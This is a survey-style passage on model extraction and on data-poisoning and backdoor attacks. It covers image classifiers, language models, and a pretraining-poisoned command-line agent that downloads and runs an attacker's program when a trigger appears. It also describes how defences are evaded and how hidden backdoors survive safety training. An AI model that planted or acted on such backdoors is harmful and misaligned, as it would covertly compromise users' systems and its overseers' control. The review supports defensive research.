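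In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) treated extraction as codebreaking, with the weights as the secret key. They recovered deeper networks one layer at a time. Once attackers know the first layer, they can calculate its outputs and treat them as the inputs to the second. Their largest network recognised handwritten digits and had 100,480 weights. They recovered it in under an hour with about 3 million queries, and no weight was off by more than about 0.000000001. The largest error with the 2019 method was about 0.3. Their deepest network had three hidden layers but only 1,110 weights.

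The 2020 attack needed a polynomial number of queries, but finding the side on which each unit is active took exponential time in general. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) showed how to do this in polynomial time. The attacker nudges the input so that a unit's z moves up or down from zero. The unit passes the change to later layers only if it turns on, so the direction that changes the output more is probably the active side. Other units in the layer also react to the nudge, so the attacker has to compare the two directions at many points.

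### Extracting networks from labels

With labels alone, the attacker can't measure the output's slope. But the boundary between two labels is made of flat pieces, and it bends where a unit switches on or off. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that collects many points on these bends, groups the points that belong to the same unit and solves for that unit's weights. The attack takes polynomial time in theory, but in experiments on trained networks the researchers looked inside the network for some steps, and they estimated that grouping a million points would take weeks.

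In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) reduced the time for grouping 2,000 points from an estimated 847 hours to about a minute. They also recovered the two convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, from labels alone. This took less than 13 hours but about 2.1 billion queries, or roughly 800,000 for each of the approximately 2,500 weights in those layers.

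*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) reports the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep networks without access to their internals. The 2024 method finds a unit's active side by following the label boundary from 100 to 1,000 bends per unit. Ito and colleagues instead compare the boundary's directions on either side of bends they have already collected. On the active side, the unit's own weights influence the boundary's direction, so the alignment between the weights and that direction varies more from bend to bend. About 50 bends per unit are usually enough, with no further queries.

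Their networks had four or six hidden layers of just 16 units. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 test inputs, but these inputs were random noise, not real images. Extraction may also become much harder in deeper networks. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) argues that extraction isn't always polynomial, because the switches of some units become exponentially harder to observe as depth increases.

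### The largest network recovered so far

Language models consist of a stack of transformer blocks. Each block has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes the result. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, dated 3 December, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) recovered a complete block with 1,049,088 weights. The block was synthetic and not part of a trained language model. It appears to be the largest complete network that anyone has recovered from its answers, although other researchers have recovered the last layer of some commercial language models.

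The attacker sees only the block's final output, which mixes the effects of both parts. Zheng and colleagues separate them by starting with a single token, represented by a list of numbers x. With only one token, attention has nothing to combine and simply multiplies a rescaled version of the input, u, by an unknown matrix M. The attacker then sends −x. For small inputs, the feed-forward network's main contribution is quadratic, so it is the same for x and −x and cancels when the attacker subtracts one output F from the other:

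½[F(x) − F(−x)] − x ≈ uM

The remaining error shrinks with the cube of u. Repeating this in enough directions gives M. The attacker can then calculate the feed-forward network's inputs and outputs, recover its weights, and use longer sequences to separate the eight "heads" that make up the attention part. Finally, the attacker adjusts all the weights together to fit the block's outputs.

This version of the block uses units called SwiGLU, whose slopes change continuously. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues expected their attack to fail on any network that wasn't piecewise linear.

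Zheng and colleagues needed between 0.26 and 0.47 queries per weight for their largest blocks. They could use fewer queries than weights because each answer was a list of 256 numbers. When the block calculated with 64-bit numbers, the relative error in the copy's outputs was about 2 in a million billion. With the two 16-bit formats they tested, which are closer to what language models use, the errors were at most 0.1% and 0.8%.

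### What answers cannot reveal

Even a perfect attack doesn't recover the weights exactly as the owner stored them. Every output stays the same if the owner swaps two units in a layer along with their connections, or doubles a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halves its outgoing weights. In attention, some pairs of matrices affect the output only through their product, so an attacker can't tell from the answers how the product splits into two factors. If a unit never switches on for any permitted input, its weights don't affect the answers and can't be recovered from them.

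Attackers therefore aim for functional equivalence, which means that the copy f̂ satisfies

f̂(x) = f(x) for every permitted input x

To allow for small errors, Carlini and colleagues call two models (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent if their outputs differ by at most ε on at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs. Fidelity is a weaker goal, because it only requires agreement on the kinds of input the attacker cares about.

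A thief needs only a functionally equivalent copy, which makes the same predictions as the original, including the same mistakes. The thief can run the copy without paying and study its weights to find inputs that fool the original. The copy serves both purposes even if its units are in a different order from the original's.

Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extraction meets Distillation* that high agreement between two models on a set of test inputs doesn't identify the weights, since quite different networks can give the same predictions on those inputs.

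### Why the method stops short of language models

If one-way functions exist, no efficient attack can exactly copy every possible network. This follows from Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoor based on digital signatures, which can't be found by querying the network without the key. An attacker who queried the original network and the backdoored one would get the same answers and build the same copy, which must be wrong for at least one of them. But the copy could still be right on every input the attacker can find, which is enough for most thieves' purposes.

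Carlini and colleagues also cite a proof that networks with random weights become exponentially harder to learn as depth increases. The proof applies to learning algorithms that receive only statistical averages over examples, whereas an extraction attacker chooses each input and sees the exact output. Neither proof shows that ordinary trained networks are hard to copy.

Limited numerical precision has been a more immediate obstacle. Suppose an API rounds outputs to three decimal places and the attacker measures a slope with two inputs 0.001 apart. Each output can be off by up to 0.0005, so the difference can be off by up to 0.001 and the slope by up to 1. Inputs further apart would reduce this error, but another unit might then switch between them. Errors in one layer also carry over into the next. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the polynomial-time attacks relied on high precision,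 typically 64-bit, and relatively small or simple networks.

Low precision doesn't seem to be a dependable defence, though. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) reports that rounding disrupts the original attack but doesn't generally prevent extraction. Zheng and colleagues overcame the disruption at 16 bits by fitting a model to outputs from widely spaced inputs and calculating slopes from that model.

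Deep layers remain difficult to recover. In Biswas and colleagues' largest network, the attack recovered no ReLU units in the deepest hidden layer, even with access to the network's internal values. It recovered 51 to 57 units when the network used "leaky" ReLU, which passes on a small fraction of negative values instead of replacing them with zero. Zheng and colleagues describe a November 2026 attack by Lin and co-workers on transformers with several blocks. Those transformers were small and synthetic, and the attack used 128-bit arithmetic and the final internal values for every token.

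Zheng and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the block's design, can enter any list of numbers as a token and receives the complete output. They also leave out positional encodings, which language models commonly use to represent word order. A commercial API provides much less access. A chatbot customer can enter only tokens from a fixed vocabulary and usually receives text instead of the numbers behind it, and the provider may keep the design secret. Size is another problem, since a language model with 520 billion weights is about 500,000 times as large as the block that Zheng and colleagues recovered. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, consider full recovery impractical for models with billions of weights. For now, someone who wants to copy a language model through its API has to train a surrogate on its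 answers.

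## Experiments on poisoning image and text classifiers

Researchers measure how much poisoning damages an ordinary model by poisoning a dataset, training a model on it and counting how often the attack works. Estimating the success rate reliably can take hundreds of training runs, so most early experiments used small image classifiers. Later attacks build on four of these experiments.

### One crafted digit

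In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked classifiers that tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 7 and 1. A support vector machine draws the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two classes. The attacker starts with a picture of a 7 labelled as a 1, trains the classifier on it and the clean data, and calculates how each pixel affects the error on a separate set of images. The attacker then changes the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeats these steps until the error stops rising.

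In the runs that Biggio and colleagues show, adding one crafted image to a training set of 100 raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. This is far above the error of about 1% that Kearns and Li's bound makes unavoidable at this poison rate. The attacker chose the false label and knew both the learning algorithm and the whole training set. Biggio and colleagues call knowing the training set generally unrealistic, but suggest that an attacker could use similar data instead.

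Optimised poison later worked on text too. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) added 3% poison to two datasets. This raised the error of a spam filter from 3% to 24% and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%. For deep neural networks, solving the attacker's two-level problem directly required too much computation.

### Patches that change the label

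In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted backdoors in neural networks. They copied some of the training digits, added a bright pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner, and changed each label to the next digit. The trained network mislabelled more than 99% of test images that contained the pixel or pattern. Its error rate on ordinary digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a clean network, so routine testing would not have exposed the backdoor. The attack worked when 10% of the training images were poisoned.

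They then used a dataset of 8,612 images of US traffic signs, with triggers about the size of a Post-it note. The network classified over 90% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake, with 95% confidence, on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it stuck to it. The backdoor also partly persisted when they retrained the final layers to recognise Swedish signs. Accuracy was then 74.9% on ordinary signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

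The attacker in *BadNets* trains the model and hands it over, so they can adjust the training settings as well as the data. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) showed that poisoned data alone can be enough to plant a backdoor. Among the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, they placed 250 mislabelled images with a small mark, in some cases a single pixel. After normal training, the network gave the attacker's label to about 90% of marked test images. Zhao and colleagues describe a later attack by Jha and co-workers that plants a backdoor by changing only labels.

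### How a correctly labelled image can poison

Anyone checking the training data by eye could notice a false label, such as a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker can poison a classifier without false labels.

An image classifier converts a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer uses them to choose a label. Developers often download a network that someone else trained and retrain only the last layer on their own images. An attacker might want such a classifier to mistake a particular photograph of a fish, the target, for a dog.

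1. The attacker downloads the same network and picks an ordinary photograph of a dog, called the base.
2. The attacker alters the dog's pixels slightly until the network gives it almost the same features as the fish. This is a feature collision. To a person, the picture still looks like the original dog.
3. The developer collects the altered picture and correctly labels it "dog".
4. The developer trains the last layer, which receives only the features and so can barely distinguish the altered dog from the fish. As training moves the boundary to put the altered dog among the dogs, the fish usually ends up there too.

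In the second step, the attacker looks for the image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f gives the features, t is the target, b is the base and β sets how closely the result must resemble the base.

Shafahi and colleagues tried this on 1,099 targets with 1,800 clean training photographs. One altered image was enough for every target, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The attacker knew the network and its weights but not the training data. The setting favoured the attack because the last layer had more weights than training images and could fit every image, including the altered one.

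A single poisoned image failed when the developer retrained all the layers, because the early layers learned features that separated it from the target. Shafahi and colleagues instead used 50 poisoned images, each blended with a faint copy of the target. On a small network trained on CIFAR-10, this made the classifier mistake the target bird for a dog about 60% of the time.

A poisoned image whose features match the target's in one network may not match them in another. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, therefore surrounded the target in feature space with several poisoned images and optimised them against several networks at once. Nightshade, a tool that artists use against image generators, also alters pictures so that their features match those of something else.

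### Matching gradients

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a way to poison large networks trained from scratch. Training changes the weights in small steps, and the gradient of the loss determines the direction of each step. If an attacker could add the target to the training data with a false label, its gradient would push the network towards the mistake. Geiping and colleagues instead altered correctly labelled images until their combined gradient pointed in nearly the same direction. They minimised

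1 − (g_t · g_p)/(‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

where g_t is the gradient for the falsely labelled target and g_p is the combined gradient of the poisoned images. The expression is zero when the two point in exactly the same direction. The attacker can calculate both with one pretrained network and doesn't need the rest of the training data, but does need to know the design of the victim's network.

Researchers tested the gradient matching attack on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Altering 0.05% of the images, by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, made a newly trained network misclassify the target 80% of the time. Preparing the poison took less than four hours on one graphics processor, whereas they estimated that an earlier method would have taken over 500 days. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images poisoned, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time and feature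 collision 1.25%.

The attack was less reliable when the attacker knew little about the training. Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned copy of ImageNet to a Google service that trains models for customers. The attacker's label ranked first in only one of five runs, but it was in the top five in all of them. Researchers have since adapted gradient matching to lower a model's overall accuracy.

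### Attacks under a common test

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) compared attacks that earlier researchers had tested under different conditions. They recreated the original tests, then changed one condition at a time. Feature collision fell from 92% success to 51% when the victim used a standard training method with randomly cropped and flipped images. It fell to 7% when they mirrored the target photograph, a serious weakness if the target is a physical object that a camera may see from any angle. Some "clean" poison images were visibly distorted, including one of a cat that had become unrecognisable.

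They then set up a common benchmark with randomly chosen targets, a limit of 8 brightness levels and 100 trials for each CIFAR-10 result. The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison. In the middle two columns, the victim trained only the last layer. Bullseye Polytope is a later variant of feature collision, and the two backdoor attacks use correctly labelled images without a visible trigger.

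| Attack | Original conditions | Network known to attacker | Network unknown | Trained from scratch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope (Zhu and colleagues) | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | – | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Gradient matching | – | – | – | 26% |

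The original experiments showed that the attacks were possible, but not how likely they were to work elsewhere. Some used only one pair of classes, such as frogs and airplanes, and as few as ten trials. The poison rate was also a poor basis for comparing attacks. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept it at 1% and changed the size of the dataset, success rates changed without a consistent pattern, and the ranking of attacks could reverse.

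Attackers can adapt to the benchmark, so low scores on it don't mean that poisoning is harmless. Geiping and colleagues raised their average success rate on the from-scratch test to about 41% by optimising the poison against all three network designs used in the test. On another dataset, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 44% of the time against a network trained from scratch.

### Filtering the training data

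Outlier filters remove training examples that look unusual for their label. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) compares each image's label with the labels of its nearest neighbours in feature space. This suits feature collision attacks, because an altered dog image, still labelled as a dog, has fish images as its neighbours. But Koh and colleagues designed their text attacks to pass several kinds of filter by placing poisoned examples close together so that they didn't look isolated. The poisoned images in *Witches' Brew* don't collide with the target, and filters detected them little better than chance.

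Differentially private training can defend against poisoning without identifying the poisoned examples. Geiping and colleagues found that it could reduce their attack's success rate to below 15%, but only with a loss of more than 20 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Tran and colleagues' spectral signatures are a more sensitive filter for backdoors. A network learns to pay close attention to the trigger because it predicts the label so well, and this pulls the features of poisoned images away from those of clean ones. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, takes all the images with one label and finds the direction v in which their features vary most. Each image then gets the score

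((f(x) − m) · v)²

where m is the average of the features for that label. The defender removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network. In Tran and colleagues' tests, this brought the error on triggered images to within one percentage point of that of a clean network.

They also proved that the method works if the average features of clean and poisoned images are at least σ√(6/ε) apart, where σ bounds the standard deviation within each group and ε is the poisoned share of the images with that label. This condition is harder to meet when there is less poison, because the required distance rises from about 11σ at 5% poison to about 35σ at 0.5%.

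Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, challenged the assumption that poisoned and clean images have separable features. They kept the correct labels on some images with the trigger, so that the network couldn't rely on the trigger alone, and varied the trigger between training images. The backdoor still worked, but the poisoned images' features no longer stood out from those of clean images. Newer defences still use spectral signatures. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models of program code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) includes them in a defence for models that several parties train together.

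### Finding and removing a backdoor after training

Neural Cleanse, by Wang and co-workers, tries to reconstruct the trigger from a finished model. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the procedure. For each label, the defender searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign that label to images of every other class. A backdoor provides a shortcut, so the change for the attacker's label should be unusually small. The defender measures how unusual it is by

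|size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their median. Suppose the median size is 100, the MAD is 20 and the smallest change has size 15. The index is then 85/29.7, or about 2.9, which is above the usual threshold of 2. The defender can then retrain the model to ignore the reconstructed trigger.

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that Neural Cleanse assumes the trigger is small and works on images of any class. The method can also raise false alarms, because clean models have shortcuts too. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), the "trigger" that Neural Cleanse reconstructed for the label "airplane" looked like an airplane. The same paper notes that the search can get stuck and miss the patches it was meant to find. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*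 (2022) presents an attack that hides triggers in different colour channels. Neural Cleanse failed to detect this attack on CIFAR-10.

Pruning relies on a finding from *BadNets* that some units in the traffic-sign network activated only when the trigger was present. The defender runs clean images through the model and removes the units that stay inactive. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) showed that an attacker who controls training can defeat this by making the backdoor use the same units as normal inputs and adding inactive decoys for the defender to remove. They therefore followed pruning with further training on clean data, which eliminated most backdoors that targeted a particular label. For a backdoor that caused arbitrary errors on traffic signs, the combination reduced the attack's success rate from 99% to 29%, or from 90% to 37% if the attacker had prepared for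 pruning.

All these defences assume something about the attack. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj et al., 2023) shows that such assumptions are unavoidable and points out that an attacker who knows them can try to violate them. Certificates avoid this problem for a limited amount of poison, but with the loss of accuracy already described.

### Recent tests of defences

*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. About 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. BadNets was still among the most common test attacks eight years after its publication.

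Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments with 15 defences and five attacks. The table gives average results for some of the defences on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, at a poison rate of 1%.

| Defence | Method | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Spectral signatures | Removes outlying images and retrains | 63.5% | 57.9% |
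| PDB | Plants the defender's own backdoor to override the attacker's | 36.7% | 64.8% |
| NAD | Fine-tunes the model with guidance from a cleaner copy | 33.2% | 64.5% |
| MetaSift | Selects training images that are probably clean | 22.7% | 12.3% |
| Trap and Replace | Confines the backdoor to one part of the network and replaces that part | 18.1% | 55.2% |

MetaSift was the only defence that worked on ImageNet, where it kept the attack success rate at or below 1% and accuracy at roughly 66–80%. On CIFAR-100 it ruined the model even when there was no poison. NAD and PDB did relatively well on the smaller datasets, but on ImageNet NAD destroyed accuracy and PDB failed to finish in a reasonable time. For more than half the defences, the attack success rate also varied widely across ten runs of the same experiment.

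None of the 15 defences worked consistently across datasets. Abad and colleagues used the default settings throughout, so careful tuning might improve some of the results. But they also used the same attacks against every defence, and an attacker who tailored the poison to a particular defence could do better. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) likewise finds no class of defence that protects against all backdoors, and recommends combining several.

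Research has moved towards language models and, as Tekeste and colleagues observe, towards backdoors in pretrained checkpoints. A company that downloads a checkpoint usually can't inspect its training data, so it can't filter out poisoned examples and can only use methods that work on a finished model.

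## Experiments on poisoning language models

Developers train larger language models on more text. If an attacker must poison a fixed share of that text, attacks get harder as models grow, since 0.1% of a training set is 12 million tokens when the set has 12 billion, but 260 million when it has 260 billion. Attacks get easier if a fixed number of documents is enough, because a larger collection offers more places to plant them. Early experiments on pretraining assumed a fixed share.

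### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, in line with Hoffmann and co-workers' estimate of the best amount. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and dataset size. For each combination, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data and ran each setup three times.

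Each poisoned document started with the opening of an ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The attack aims to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appears. Zhang and co-workers introduced it in 2024. It is harmless, but researchers can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, whereas a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers shows up only after a model has been trained to refuse. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

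With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the poison rate was

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

For the smallest model, which was trained on 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the training data. The rates differ by a factor of more than 20, but the effect was about the same. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training, after a model had trained on a certain number of poisoned documents.

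A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to undo what the model has learned about the trigger. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution. By contrast, Halder and colleagues found that general degradation on clean text follows a power law in the poison rate.

Souly and colleagues call the number of poisoned documents needed "near-constant", and their data don't support a much stronger claim. They tested only three counts, so the minimum could be anywhere between 100 and 250 and could vary with model size. The similar timing during training suggests that it doesn't vary much. The largest model had 13 billion weights, so it is an extrapolation to say that 250 documents would be enough for a model many times that size.

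### Changing the mixture and the stage

Full pretraining runs are expensive, so Souly and colleagues tested other conditions on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. They resumed training from the halfway point and taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%, the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

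The distribution of the poison made some difference. A model processes its training data in batches and adjusts its weights once per batch. When each batch contained a lot of poison, the model needed more poisoned examples in total to learn the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suspect that learning the backdoor takes a minimum number of adjustments, however many poisoned examples go into each one. This would rarely matter to a real attacker, whose documents would be scattered across many batches.

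The amount of clean text the model had already seen made little difference. The researchers poisoned checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and near the end, using the same learning rate. Four batches containing only poisoned data were enough each time.

At first, the poisoned model also switched languages after strings that merely resembled the trigger. Further training on clean data quickly corrected this but weakened the real backdoor only slowly. Poisoning early therefore gives an attacker some advantage, since the later clean training makes the backdoor more precise and harder to find by accident. The poisoned model scored almost the same as the clean model on standard benchmarks.

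The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success rate. They got similar results with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public API.

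Souly and colleagues tested two simple behaviours, gibberish and language switching, and leave open whether more complex ones need more poisoned data. They also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Their pretraining attacks did not survive a limited test with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to models that have only been pretrained, which few people use directly.

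### Backdoors that survive to the finished agent

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, traced a backdoor from pretraining to a finished command-line agent, which carries out tasks by issuing text commands to a computer. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text and poisoned only this stage.

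The models then went through three stages of post-training on clean data. Supervised fine-tuning taught them to hold conversations and use commands. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then adjusted them using pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate model to predict preferences. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded them for completing computer tasks that a program could check.

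The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The command is fixed, but the attacker can replace the program at any time, so the backdoor can do new kinds of damage long after training.

Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation marks, which the attacker has to plant in something the agent will read, such as a message or a web page. The other was any file path containing the name of a particular company. Such paths appear in ordinary requests from people who work there, so the attacker doesn't need to do anything once the model is in use.

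The table gives success rates after all three stages with 0.1% poison, averaged over three training runs. In the columns for 32 tries, a prompt counts as a success if the agent issued the command at least once. The brackets give the lowest and highest rates among the three runs.

| Weights | Company path, 32 tries | Company path, one try | Rare string, 32 tries | Rare string, one try |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
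| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues prefer the figures for 32 tries because an agent in use will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The figures for one try better describe a single encounter. If every prompt with the rare string had a 1.8% chance of success on each try, 32 tries would produce at least one success on about 44% of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated on a small group of prompts.

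The poisoned data caused the backdoor, since models trained without it never issued the command. Poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts when the prompt had no trigger. They also did as well as clean models on tests of general ability and command-line skill. The company path worked as a trigger even when the exact path had never appeared in the training data.

The two triggers are harder to compare because they appeared in different kinds of task. The prompts with a company path were requests to set something up, for which downloading and running a script is natural. The prompts with the rare string were unrelated tasks, and Hu and colleagues had deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything. Their trigger-free prompts were general command-line tasks and didn't include matching set-up requests with other paths. Part of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5%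 may therefore come from the requests rather than the triggers.

Both triggers were more successful in larger models. All three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so each saw the same number and proportion of poisoned documents. Larger models therefore retained more of the same poison, but the experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents needed for an attack stays constant as the training data grows.

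### Stating a rule or demonstrating it

Hu and colleagues also compared two ways of writing the poisoned documents. A demonstration is an imitation chat in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. A declaration reads like ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a software change, and states that the trigger calls for the command.

Demonstrations are closer to what the agent will eventually do, but they succeeded much less often than declarations. In the largest model, declarations succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the company path and demonstrations on 3.2%. With the rare string, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%.

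Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach the agent a way of responding in chats, which the many clean chats in post-training can overwrite, whereas declarations teach it a supposed fact about the world. Clean chats show the agent how to use commands but never mention that fact, so they don't correct it, and the agent can apply it in a chat format that the poison never used. Earlier work had found that documents stating an invented fact can lead a model to act on it.

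The results at each stage fit this account. In the largest model, success with the company path averaged 30.2% after pretraining, with runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. It rose to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning trained the model to act as an agent, and the later stages barely changed it. But Hu and colleagues didn't test what the models believed, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. The demonstrations were also at a disadvantage because they were all written in chat formats other than the developer's, which an attacker can't know in advance.

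### The same amount of poison, different results

At a poison rate of 0.1%, Hu and colleagues' training data contained 100 million poisoned tokens in about 500,000 documents. That is some 240 times the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Their lowest rate, 0.0005%, is a closer match:

0.0005% × 100,000,000,000 = 500,000 tokens

These tokens made up 2,500 short documents. In the largest model, with the rare string, the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts. A similar amount of poison had reliably made Souly and colleagues' models write gibberish.

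The 1.4% success rate comes from a single training run. With 20 times as much poison (a poisoning rate of 0.01%), the attack succeeded only 0.8% of the time, so random variation between runs was at least as large as the effect of the extra poison. Some trace of the backdoor does seem to have survived, since the agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger. Hu and colleagues didn't test these low rates with the company path, which had worked far better at 0.1%, so nobody yet knows how few documents that attack would need.

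The results of the two experiments are compatible. Planting a simple behaviour in a pretrained model takes few documents, while planting an action that reliably persists in the finished agent has so far taken many more.

### When clean training switches a backdoor off

Post-training can also suppress a backdoor almost completely. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, planted one in four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights during supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data contained 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of these, or 90 examples, made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that ended with a trigger phrase. The researchers then trained the models on clean preference data with either DPO or reinforcement learning using proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Both methods reduced the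 attack's success rate to almost zero.

However, the backdoor was not always gone. When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 5% of the preference data for PPO, this had almost no effect on its own. Combined with the earlier poison, which had also seemed harmless after clean training, it restored the backdoor in the larger models but not in the smallest. With DPO, the poisoned preferences accounted for most of the effect. In the smallest model, poisoning 1.5% of the preferences gave a success rate of 92.8% without any earlier poison, while poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preferences gave 100%.

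An attacker who wants to revive a backdoor probably needs the same trigger at both stages. When the triggers differed, the earlier trigger had only a small effect after DPO and no measurable effect after PPO. A clean round of DPO between fine-tuning and PPO also largely prevented revival.

This result appears to conflict with Hu and colleagues' finding that a backdoor survived clean DPO almost unchanged. Both teams drew their preference data from the same public collection by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The most plausible explanation is that the backdoors triggered different behaviours. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, which those preferences discourage. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the model gave a malicious command as the answer to a routine computing task, and training on preferences about harmful conversations would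 do little to change such answers.

Zhang and co-workers (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters to produce several behaviours. According to Souly and colleagues, a backdoor that made the models output gibberish survived both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but backdoors that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) report in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* that a poison rate of 0.001% was enough for the gibberish attack.

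The experiments also differ in that Hu and colleagues poisoned pretraining with about half a million documents, while Sanderson and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning with fewer than 200 examples. The most direct test of the explanation would be to plant both behaviours in one model by the same method and then apply the same clean training, but nobody has done this.

Other evidence on whether attacks survive later training is mixed. Hu and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues' attacks as having survived fine-tuning and DPO, but Souly and colleagues report that the attacks did not survive post-training. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2024 that backdoors they had deliberately fine-tuned into a Claude model survived safety training, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. These backdoors didn't come from pretraining data, so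 the result is stronger evidence about tampered models than about poisoned web text.

### False medical claims without a trigger

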